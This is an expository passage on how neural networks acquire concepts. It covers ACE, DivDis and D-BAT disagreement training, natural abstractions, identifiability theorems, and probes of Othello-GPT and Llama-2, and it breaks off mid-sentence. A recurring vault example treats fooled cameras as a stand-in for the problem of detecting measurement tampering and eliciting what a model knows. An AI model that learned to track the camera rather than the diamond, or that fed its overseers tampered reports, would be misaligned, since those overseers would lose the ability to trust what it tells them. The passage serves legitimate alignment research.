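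When two concepts are perfectly correlated in the training data, a network may not learn the intended one at all. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, and trained networks on data where each digit always appeared with the same class of image. When the halves later conflicted, the networks classified every picture by its digit. A new last layer could identify the bottom image well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

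A control makes the clothing result less encouraging. A network trained only on the top digit, which had never seen any clothes, could also tell coats from dresses about 92% of the time once it had a new last layer. General-purpose features for recognising digits were apparently enough. Training on the whole picture clearly helped only when both halves were digits, with 99% accuracy against 92%.

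### Learning both concepts

If the labels fit two concepts equally well, a network could be trained to learn both. Lee and colleagues describe a classifier whose labelled pictures all show cows on grass or camels on sand. Their method, DivDis, also uses unlabelled pictures, some of which show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The network has shared early layers and two or more separate last layers, called *heads*. Every head has to match the labels, and an extra loss term makes the heads classify the unlabelled pictures differently.

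DivDis makes the heads' answers statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer does not help predict another's. The extra term is the mutual information between the answers, which is zero when they are independent. Lee and colleagues did not maximise disagreement because a head that always contradicts another on the unlabelled pictures would be relying on the same features.

Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT does ask for maximal disagreement. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, give its extra loss for each unlabelled picture as

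−log[*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of "cow" from two models. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models disagree, so the loss is zero when one is certain of a cow and the other of a camel. D-BAT trains its models one after another, starting with an ordinary one.

Both methods build in an assumption about the *mix rate*, which is how often the concepts disagree in the unlabelled data:

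*r* = P(*C*₁(*x*) ≠ *C*₂(*x*)).

Independent concepts disagree half the time if each divides the pictures evenly, so DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 0.5. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 1. Benoit and colleagues confirmed this on pictures that combined digits with cars and trucks. Each method's accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points at other mix rates. It fell to chance when the concepts never disagreed, because the unlabelled pictures then contain nothing to separate them.

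### ACE and a worked example

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, propose a method that needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, which we can call *m*. Its loss has two parts,

*L* = *L*₁ + *λL*₂,

where *λ* sets the weight of the second. *L*₁ is the usual loss of both heads on the labelled pictures. To compute *L*₂ for two heads and *N* unlabelled pictures, ACE first finds the *k* = *Nm*/2 pictures for which "camel" from head 1 and "cow" from head 2 is most probable. Call this set *A*. It then finds the *k* pictures for which the opposite disagreement is most probable, set *B*. The second part of the loss is

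*L*₂ = mean over *A* of [−log(1 − *p*₁) − log *p*₂] + mean over *B* of [−log *p*₁ − log(1 − *p*₂)].

ACE trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the pictures where they already disagree most, and does not train them to disagree on the rest.

Here is an invented example with six unlabelled pictures early in training. The descriptions are for the reader; the algorithm sees only pixels.

| Picture | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Camel from head 1, cow from head 2 | Cow from head 1, camel from head 2 |
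|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Another cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Another camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.092 |
| Cow on sand | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.420 |
| Camel on grass | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.385 | 0.135 |

The last two columns multiply the heads' probabilities. For the camel on grass, for example, (1 − 0.45) × 0.70 = 0.385. The animal and the background conflict in two of the six pictures, so the true mix rate is 1/3. If we set *m* to 1/3 as well, *k* is 1. Set *A* then contains the camel on grass and set *B* the cow on sand. With natural logarithms,

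*L*₂ = (−log 0.55 − log 0.70) + (−log 0.60 − log 0.70) ≈ 1.82.

Training pushes head 1 towards "camel" for the camel on grass and "cow" for the cow on sand. It pushes head 2 towards "cow" for the camel on grass and "camel" for the cow on sand. Head 1 therefore learns to classify the animal, and head 2 learns to classify the background. Training has turned a small initial difference between the heads into two distinct concepts, and with slightly different starting weights the heads might have swapped roles.

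Now suppose we set *m* to 1, so that *k* is 3. Set *A* would also include a cow on grass, and training would push head 1 to call it a camel. The cow on sand would be in both set *A* and set *B*, so training would push each head towards both answers for that picture. The other two methods have similar trouble with these six pictures. DivDis would penalise a perfect animal head and a perfect background head for sharing about 0.08 bits of information, and D-BAT would push them to disagree about all six pictures. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE gives the correct pair of concepts the lowest possible loss exactly when the assumed rate for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true one.

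The researchers tested the methods on six image and text datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with *m* set to 0.1 did best when the true rate was 0.1, but did worse as the rate rose. With *m* at 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected. ACE therefore tolerates a wider range of rates than either, but it still needs a bound that is fairly close to the true rate without exceeding it. The researchers suggest trying a range of bounds and choosing the highest one before the loss on held-back data rises sharply. However, they used the correct answers to decide what counted as a sharp rise, and a real user wouldn't have those.

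On the standard version of Waterbirds, which includes some labelled exceptions, ACE with *m* at 0.5 produced one head that classified the bird correctly in 92.8% of test pictures and another that classified the background correctly in 90.7%. ACE had no background labels. DivDis scored 91.0% and 72.9%. On the worst combination of bird and background, however, ACE's bird head scored 70.9%, well below what a new last layer achieves with balanced labels.

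### Choosing a concept for the vault

In these experiments, Daniels and colleagues used the true labels to decide which head stood for which concept, but a real user would have to choose another way. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, labelling a few of them, and keeping the head that gets the most right. A single labelled picture, such as one of a cow on sand, could be enough. When the two concepts were completely correlated, DivDis did better with four such labels than two methods that adjusted an ordinary network did with 128.

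In the vault example, the choice between heads again depends on who supplies those labels. If one head has learned "there is a diamond" and the other has learned "the camera shows a diamond", the jeweller's labels will favour the first head, while labels from the person watching the screen will favour the second.

Before that, the two heads have to learn those concepts, which requires unlabelled recordings that contain some sign of tampering. The heads would also disagree mostly in one direction, since a thief wants the camera to show a diamond that is gone, not to hide one that is still there. Daniels and colleagues drop one of the two sets from the loss when they apply ACE to tampered measurements, and the owner could do the same. This would also help the owner choose between the heads, because the one that outputs "diamond absent" when they disagree would be the natural candidate for the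 head that tracks the diamond.

Rare thefts are a greater difficulty. With five false images in 1,000 unlabelled nights, the mix rate is 0.005. If the owner set *m* to 0.1 and allowed only one kind of disagreement, ACE would select 100 nights, and at least 95 of them would be ordinary. Lowering *m* to 0.005 would match the mix rate, but training usually handles a small batch at a time. Only about 27% of random batches of 64, the size Daniels and colleagues used for unlabelled pictures, would include a theft. The other batches would contain no theft for ACE to select.

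Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can also disagree because of unrelated features while still matching the labels. If no labelled recording shows a visitor, one head could learn "the camera shows a diamond and nobody has visited", which would raise the alarm whenever a guard dusted the pedestal. A few labelled recordings of harmless visits would rule this out, but the owner has to think of including them. Benoit and colleagues found that using more than two heads to cover more possibilities brought no meaningful improvement. They also found that, by changing the unlabelled data, they could make one network design succeed while another did no better than guessing, and then reverse the result.

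Instead of waiting for thieves, the owner could stage thefts by taking the diamond out and hanging a photograph of it in front of the lens. The owner would know where the diamond was and could label these recordings correctly, so a new last layer might then be enough. But the labels would separate the diamond from its picture only for the kinds of theft the owner had thought to stage, and the network might learn to recognise the owner's photograph instead.

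## Why training to predict data might recover its hidden causes

If the network already had a concept of the diamond before training on any of the owner's labels, the labels would only need to pick that concept out. There are reasons to expect self-supervised training to produce such a concept, because the contents of the vault cause the frames that the network learns to predict. The case rests on an informal argument about useful summaries, theorems about when data determine their causes, and measurements of how similar different networks are.

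### Summaries of what matters far away

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, starts from the fact that most details of an object don't affect anything far from it. Someone across a field can't detect the exact position of each molecule in a tree, because the random motion of the air wipes out its effects. The information that does reach them fits in a much shorter summary. Wentworth calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarises everything about a thing that is relevant far away, and the summary doesn't depend much on what we count as far.

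In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth states the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in three parts: many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they come from information that is relevant at a distance. He has proved the telephone theorem, which is related to the third part. According to this theorem, in a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, information stays relevant over long distances only if it is preserved almost perfectly along the way.

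Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* applies this to networks. It distinguishes between containing a concept and containing it in an accessible form. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about trees, but finding the trees in it would take a complicated procedure. The simulation doesn't need the concept of a tree because it tracks every molecule. A real network can't track that much detail, so it predicts better if it keeps a summary, such as the concept of a tree, and drops the rest. Wentworth notes that some networks trained without labels have a single neuron, or a single direction among their activations, that responds to trees.

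In the essay, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, would end up with a similarly simple internal version of human values. He later gave at least an 85% chance to the narrower claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure that the values themselves are.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a network with limited capacity will represent a concept in an accessible form. Wentworth concedes in the interview that a system could encrypt its inputs, process what looks like noise, and decrypt the result, and still behave optimally. He expects training to favour more readable structure because it favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights or the data. That is plausible, but he hasn't proved it.

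Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do prove something about two agents who make the same predictions using different hidden variables. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. A hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ), and Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

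The first condition means that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common. The second means that either observation alone is enough to determine Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. A natural latent used by one agent is a function of whatever hidden variable the other agent uses to account for the same observations. No weaker condition guarantees this, because the other agent might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its hidden variable. The function could be very complicated, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the concept is accessible in the other agent, even though it must be present.

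Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, accepts part of this picture and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts about actions to differ more from human ones, and the largest differences to be in concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works, such as "easy to understand" and human values. Wentworth replied that an AI might still have such concepts for predicting people, though it would use them very differently from people. Their disagreement matters less for the vault, since what counts as a diamond doesn't depend on how the observer's mind works.

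### When data determine their causes

Statisticians make the question more exact by supposing that hidden variables *z* produce the data *x* through some unknown function, *x* = *g*(*z*). *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) calls a learned representation *identifiable* if it recovers the hidden variables up to a restricted class of transformations.

Data alone may not be enough. Imagine that only two things vary in the vault recordings: how far the diamond is from the centre of its pedestal, *z*₁, and how far the camera has turned, *z*₂. Let them be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

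*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation of 45 degrees gives

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

These also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent Gaussian variables. A network that used *u*₁ and *u*₂ could produce exactly the same distribution of recordings. Yet neither variable would stand for the diamond or the camera, and both would change if only the diamond moved.

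A linear probe could still recover the diamond's position, because *z*₁ = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2. But we could also rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which twists the plane into a spiral. This also leaves the distribution unchanged, but no weighted sum of the new variables gives *z*₁. To rule out such cases, we need further information, such as which frames were consecutive.

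*Contrastive training* uses this kind of information. It makes a network's activations similar for related pictures, such as neighbouring frames, and different for unrelated ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that it recovers the hidden variables under these assumptions:

- Different hidden states always produce different pictures.
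- The hidden state is a point on a sphere, and every point is equally likely.
- The hidden states of related pictures cluster together in a particular way, with *p*(*z*′ | *z*) proportional to exp(*κ* *z*·*z*′), where *κ* sets how tightly.
- The network is flexible enough to match this distribution, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited supply of unrelated pictures.

Let *h*(*z*) be the activations that a hidden state *z* produces. At the lowest loss, *h*(*z*)·*h*(*z*′) is a fixed multiple of *z*·*z*′ for every pair, so the network preserves all the angles between hidden states. It can only rotate or reflect the hidden states and rescale them all by the same factor. The network then recovers the hidden variables as well as the Gaussian example suggests we can hope for.

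To test a related version of the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures of an object above a coloured floor, lit by a spotlight. Ten hidden variables determined each picture. When related pictures fitted the theorem's assumptions, weighted sums of the activations explained 96.7% of the variation in the hidden variables, compared with 98.7% for a network trained directly on those variables. The figure fell to 45.5% when the researchers made related pictures by cropping and changing colours, as engineers ordinarily do. Part of that drop came from forcing the activations onto a sphere, which didn't suit these hidden variables and reduced the figure to 65.7% on its own.

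Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that makes related activations similar while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. They assume independent Gaussian hidden variables that change a little between related pictures:

*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*,

where *η* is fresh noise and *ρ* is between 0 and 1. Any activation is then a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between related pictures, these parts have correlations of *ρ*, *ρ*², *ρ*³ and so on. If *ρ* is 0.9, for example, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 and the quadratic part only 0.81. Making related activations as similar as possible therefore removes everything but the linear part, and with it the spiral.

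They also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. In a test on pictures of a simulated arm with two joints, the score for linear recovery reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, but never exceeded 0.5 when the pictures came from a trained controller moving the arm towards goals. This is a serious limitation, because a lot of real video shows people and machines pursuing goals. *DSReg* (2026) addresses the leftover rotation and gives conditions for recovering each hidden variable separately, up to order and sign.

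### Whether networks converge

A third argument starts from trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

Huh and colleagues measured how similar two networks are by comparing neighbours. For each picture in a collection, they found the *k* other pictures with the most similar activations in one network, did the same in the second network, and counted how many pictures appeared in both lists. The score is the average overlap divided by *k*. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks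 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that each new task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a network that can do many tasks has fewer options left. It also argues that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. If all the data come from one world, the remaining options should reflect that world more closely as the number of tasks grows.

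Later work has weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the networks' overall geometry disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' idealised analysis implies that distances should match too, so the remaining evidence supports a weaker claim than the original.

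Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that the original comparison of pictures and captions used only 1,024 pairs. Two cars may be neighbours in such a small collection because it contains nothing closer. In a larger one, a car's nearest neighbours in a vision network are cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions that name the same make. With *k* at 10, the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When *k* grew in proportion to the collection, the score for pictures and text stayed stable, which suggests that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The original trend also did not continue among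 recent language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not establish what they agree about, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus among researchers on this. Two vision networks might agree because their images show the same world, or because the images come from similar cameras and use the same file formats. Comparing a vision network's representations with those of captions gives better evidence that the world is responsible, because captions contain no compression artefacts. But fine agreement collapses in this comparison. Broad agreement may be enough to separate diamonds from dogs, but it may not separate a diamond from a photograph of one, since both could easily have the same caption.

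### The camera is a cause too

All three arguments face the objection that the contents of the vault are only some of the causes of a recording. The lens, the sensor and the compression also affect it, and a written report depends on its writer. A perfect predictor would have to represent the camera's noise and dead pixels to give every pixel the right probability. If the guards tend to leave small incidents out of their logbook, a perfect predictor of the next entry would have to represent that habit too.

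The objection is correct, and the theorems already allow for it. Three of the ten hidden variables in Zimmermann and colleagues' pictures were the floor's colour and the spotlight's position and colour. The network could not have scored 96.7% overall without recovering these along with the object. In the theorem, *z* is whatever varies in the pictures, with no distinction between the subject and the recording.

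Limited capacity may even favour representing the camera over the diamond. A change in exposure alters every pixel, while the diamond may occupy only a few, so a small network trained to predict pixels could reduce its loss more by tracking the exposure than by tracking the diamond. The camera's effects are also widespread enough to fit Wentworth's description of what gets summarised, since a slight tint from the lens appears in every part of every frame.

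Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, identify which causes a network can safely ignore if it predicts its own later activations instead of pixels. They divide the causes of a picture into a signal *s* and a nuisance *n*. The context *c* is whatever helps to predict the signal, such as the state of the vault a moment earlier. The nuisance has to satisfy

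P(*n* | *s*, *c*) = P(*n* | *s*),

which means that once we know the signal, the context reveals nothing more about the nuisance. If the signal varies around its predicted value in a Gaussian way, and training succeeds completely, then a linear function of the activations plus a constant recovers the signal exactly.

Sensor noise that is new in every frame counts as nuisance under this definition. A permanent tint and a camera that repeats yesterday's last frame both count as signal in the theorem, like the diamond, because earlier frames help to predict them.

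Mikulasch and Zenke tested this on rendered pictures of objects under a spotlight. In one experiment, the object's position, rotation and colour were similar in both pictures of a pair, and everything else varied independently. With the most reliable training method, weighted sums of the activations explained at least 92% of the variation in each of these properties and none of the variation in the spotlight. When the pictures in a pair instead shared the lighting and background colour, the network recovered those properties with scores of at least 94% but recovered most of the object's properties poorly. The choice of pairs matters because the method recovers whatever the two pictures share. Simultaneous frames from two different cameras mainly share the vault, whereas two frames from one camera also share the camera.

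The choice of what to predict also matters. In another experiment, Mikulasch and Zenke used a simulated hopping robot whose colour and background changed at random. When networks predicted their own later activations, a linear probe could read the robot's state from them. When the networks also had to reconstruct the picture, the probe failed, and the activations encoded part of the random changes instead. The researchers attribute this to the simple component that drew the pictures, which could not model such complicated noise. A more flexible component might do better, so the result doesn't show that all pixel predictors fail.

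A network can represent both an object and the camera that recorded it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes a network that learned to fill in missing parts of microscope pictures of cells. Its activations carried both biological differences and *batch effects*, which are differences between experimental runs. A standard linear method could separate the two without retraining the network.

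A photograph in front of the vault camera's lens stays there from frame to frame and blocks the view of whatever happens behind it. A predictor that ignored the photograph would wrongly predict that a passing guard would appear on the screen. Training for accurate prediction therefore favors representing the photograph separately from the diamond, provided that the training recordings include enough nights when a photograph blocks the lens.

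### What the labels still have to choose

The more of these causes a network represents, the more concepts a label could refer to. Suppose a network trained on unlabelled recordings, some of which show thefts, has learned to represent both whether the diamond is there (*D*) and whether a photograph of the diamond covers the lens (*P*). Each variable is 0 or 1, and they are never both 1, because thieves hang the photograph only when they take the diamond. The concept "the camera shows a diamond" is then *A* = *D* + *P*.

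The owner now adds a last layer, sets all its weights to zero, and trains it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. All the labelled nights are free of tampering, so *P* is always 0. Each adjustment is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so any weight on *P* stays at zero.

If the network's activations are *D* and *P*, its output comes to depend on *D* alone, and it correctly outputs "diamond absent" on the night of a theft. If the activations are *A* and *P*, the output comes to depend on *A* alone, and the network outputs "diamond present" that night. The two networks carry the same information, and both fit every label. Their activations differ only by a linear transformation, which Mikulasch and Zenke's theorem does not determine.

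Recovering the hidden variables up to a rotation would be better, because gradient descent starting from zero gives the same answer however we rotate the activations. But Klindt and colleagues' theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent, and Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem assumes that all combinations of them are equally likely. Tampering violates both assumptions, because *D* and *P* are never both 1.

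Good concepts still reduce the number of labels needed. Wentworth observes that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every way of classifying pictures. But babies also hold and bite apples before they learn the word, so they have plenty of evidence that an apple differs from a picture of one, while a network trained only on video has much less.

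Even if an AI has a concept close to the intended one, Yudkowsky is also not confident that machine-learning methods can reliably direct the AI towards it. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either, although he has suggested that labels with the right amount of noise might help. He has more hope for finding the concept inside the network and pointing the system at it directly.

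## What probes find in models trained to predict

Board games are a good place to look for concepts of hidden things because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move. Nobody has such a complete record of the scene behind an ordinary photograph or sentence.

### Othello and chess

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million games of random legal play. The model received only the names of the squares, without a board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move.

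The moves put the discs on the board, whereas in the vault example the diamond causes the photograph. The full list of moves also determines the board exactly, so there is no equivalent of a perfect fake, where the data is the same but the object is different. But the board is still a hidden cause of what the model has to predict, because it determines which moves are legal next.

On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game with one particular opening, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

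The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions then averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed on the edited board. The average would have been 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, which is hard to explain if the model only recalls patterns from its training games.

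A nonlinear probe might compute some of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) addressed this by training linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

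A probe's high score can mislead if the answer is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with a *floor*, the best score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input. For Othello, the floor predictor uses who played on a square and how long ago, but does not compute flips. When the options are black, white and empty, it gets 80% of squares right and Garg's linear probe gets 74%, so the probe's score can be explained without a representation of the board. When the options are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%. Two games can have the same record of who played on a square and when, but differ in the square's current colour. Comparing a probe with the floor therefore comes close to testing whether its reading follows the object when a trace is held fixed, and the later linear reading, which uses "mine" and "theirs",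 passes that test.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 research programme, suggests that the model works out the board by combining many rough local rules. When someone has played on A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, one rule shifts the model towards treating the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Some nodes detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and nodes in three of the model's layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other nodes respond mainly to how many moves have passed, which is useful because corner moves are rarely legal early in the game.

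A set of rules for working out the board is still a way of representing it, although many people take such rules as evidence against a world model. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as people do, because a 60-move game would need about 60 layers and the model has eight. According to the heuristics report, the model may also be much too large for the game, which would leave it room to memorise rules that a smaller one would have to compress. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found linear board representations even in models with a single layer.

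The rules are a bigger problem for the claim that the model uses its internal board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the model probably has more than one way to predict moves. Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model allows for approximate agreement, describe Othello-GPT as a mixture of a world model and brittle heuristics.

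The remaining test changes the trace and holds the object fixed. In Othello, this means finding different lists of moves that lead to the same board and checking whether the model allows the same continuations after each. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Othello-GPT did well when trained on random games but badly when trained on championship games, even though the championship version's top prediction is legal about 95% of the time. The version trained on random games therefore passes all three tests reasonably well, which is unusual.

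Results from newer models are mixed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board. Results from chess have been less encouraging. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a program played White against models trained on chess games and chose moves that would make a board probe fail. The probe made more mistakes, but this did little to make the models play illegal moves. The result doesn't show whether the models weren't relying on the board that the probe was reading or the probe could no longer read a board that was still there. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) avoids this problem by training models to output the exact board, but its results are therefore weaker evidence about what prediction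 alone produces.

### Routes and orbits

Vafa, Chen and colleagues also trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose turns that existed, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection. But when two routes led to the same intersection, the models often allowed different onward journeys depending on the route taken. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained many streets that don't exist, some in physically impossible places. Forced detours also caused many journeys to fail.

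Here the object is the intersection and its trace is the route, so the models failed the test that changes the trace. The test is strict, because a model with a slightly inaccurate map could give inconsistent predictions for a few long journeys and still represent its approximate location. But the failures after detours suggest that the problem also affects ordinary use.

Models trained on random walks through the city did much better than those trained on the shortest routes, just as Othello-GPT had learned more about the board from random games than from championship games. Predicting efficient routes requires little knowledge of the other streets. Random Othello games include a wider range of positions, and every legal move is equally likely.

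A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), asked whether a model that predicts orbits uses Newton's law of gravitation. The law gives the force between two bodies as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. Its answers didn't follow Newton's law, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

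This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the law of gravity. A planet that orbits one star follows an ellipse, so a model can continue the curve from earlier positions without calculating any force. But the experiment tests which new tasks the model learns easily, not what its activations contain or which of them it uses. The model might represent the planets' positions well even if it has no concept of gravity. It failed to find a deeper cause, but that doesn't mean it failed any of the three tests.

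### Maps and timelines in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of the real world rather than of a game or simulation. They entered the names of 39,585 places into Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for, was 0.91 for the largest model. R² was 0.835 when they predicted the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, but only 0.36 for the locations of places within New York City.

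Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that the model might represent only which country each place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. To check, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Leaving out a place's country raised this error from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. They considered this only weak evidence that the model itself contains a map.

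One node in the smallest Llama-2 model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. Setting another node to zero made the model much worse at predicting the word "Europe" in sentences about Europe's oldest cities or tallest volcanoes. So the model uses at least some of this information. A stronger test would be to move one city on the model's internal map and check whether its answers about distances and neighbouring cities change to match.

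The main objection concerns *co-occurrence*, which is how often words appear near each other. People write about Lyon in connection with Paris, wine and French politics, so the words that usually appear near a place's name already carry a lot of information about where it is, as Li and colleagues warned.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's data by replacing the models' activations with *static vectors*. These are lists of numbers that summarise which words usually appear near a given word. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, and no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of about 0.5 for both places and years. Barenholtz then tried vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places that share a name.

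| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places (km) | R² for year of death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

Probes predict coordinates from the vectors for Wikipedia entries as well as they do from Pythia, a smaller language model, and predict dates nearly as well as they do from Llama-2. The comparison unfairly favors the vectors, because the researcher specifies which place or person each name refers to, while a language model has to infer it.

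A high R² is also less impressive than it sounds, because placing every city at the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's. Word use gives many clues about countries and regions. For example, the vectors for names of places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while the vectors for names of places further west are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue".

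Llama-2's activations contain more geographic information than each place's country. The median error in locating places from them is less than a third of the error from the static Wikipedia vectors. When Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that could be predicted from a place's country, a new probe could still partly order places within each country, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude. Most of this ordering was absent from the static vectors. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot establish that language models have maps, not that they lack them.

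Garg used a still simpler baseline, the spelling of the names. Short runs of letters predict the coordinates of world places with an R² of 0.61, presumably because names from the same language look alike. Llama-2 closes between 70% and 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so spelling alone does not explain the world map. On the New York map, the Llama-2 models score between 0.22 and 0.36, at most slightly better than spelling, which scores 0.33 partly because the names include boroughs and street numbers.

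### Why word counts contain a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows why representing the world is hard to separate from representing word co-occurrence. In its clearest example, language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and so do much simpler word vectors.

Suppose that each word *i* is most common at some time of year *t*ᵢ, and that its frequency at time *t* is

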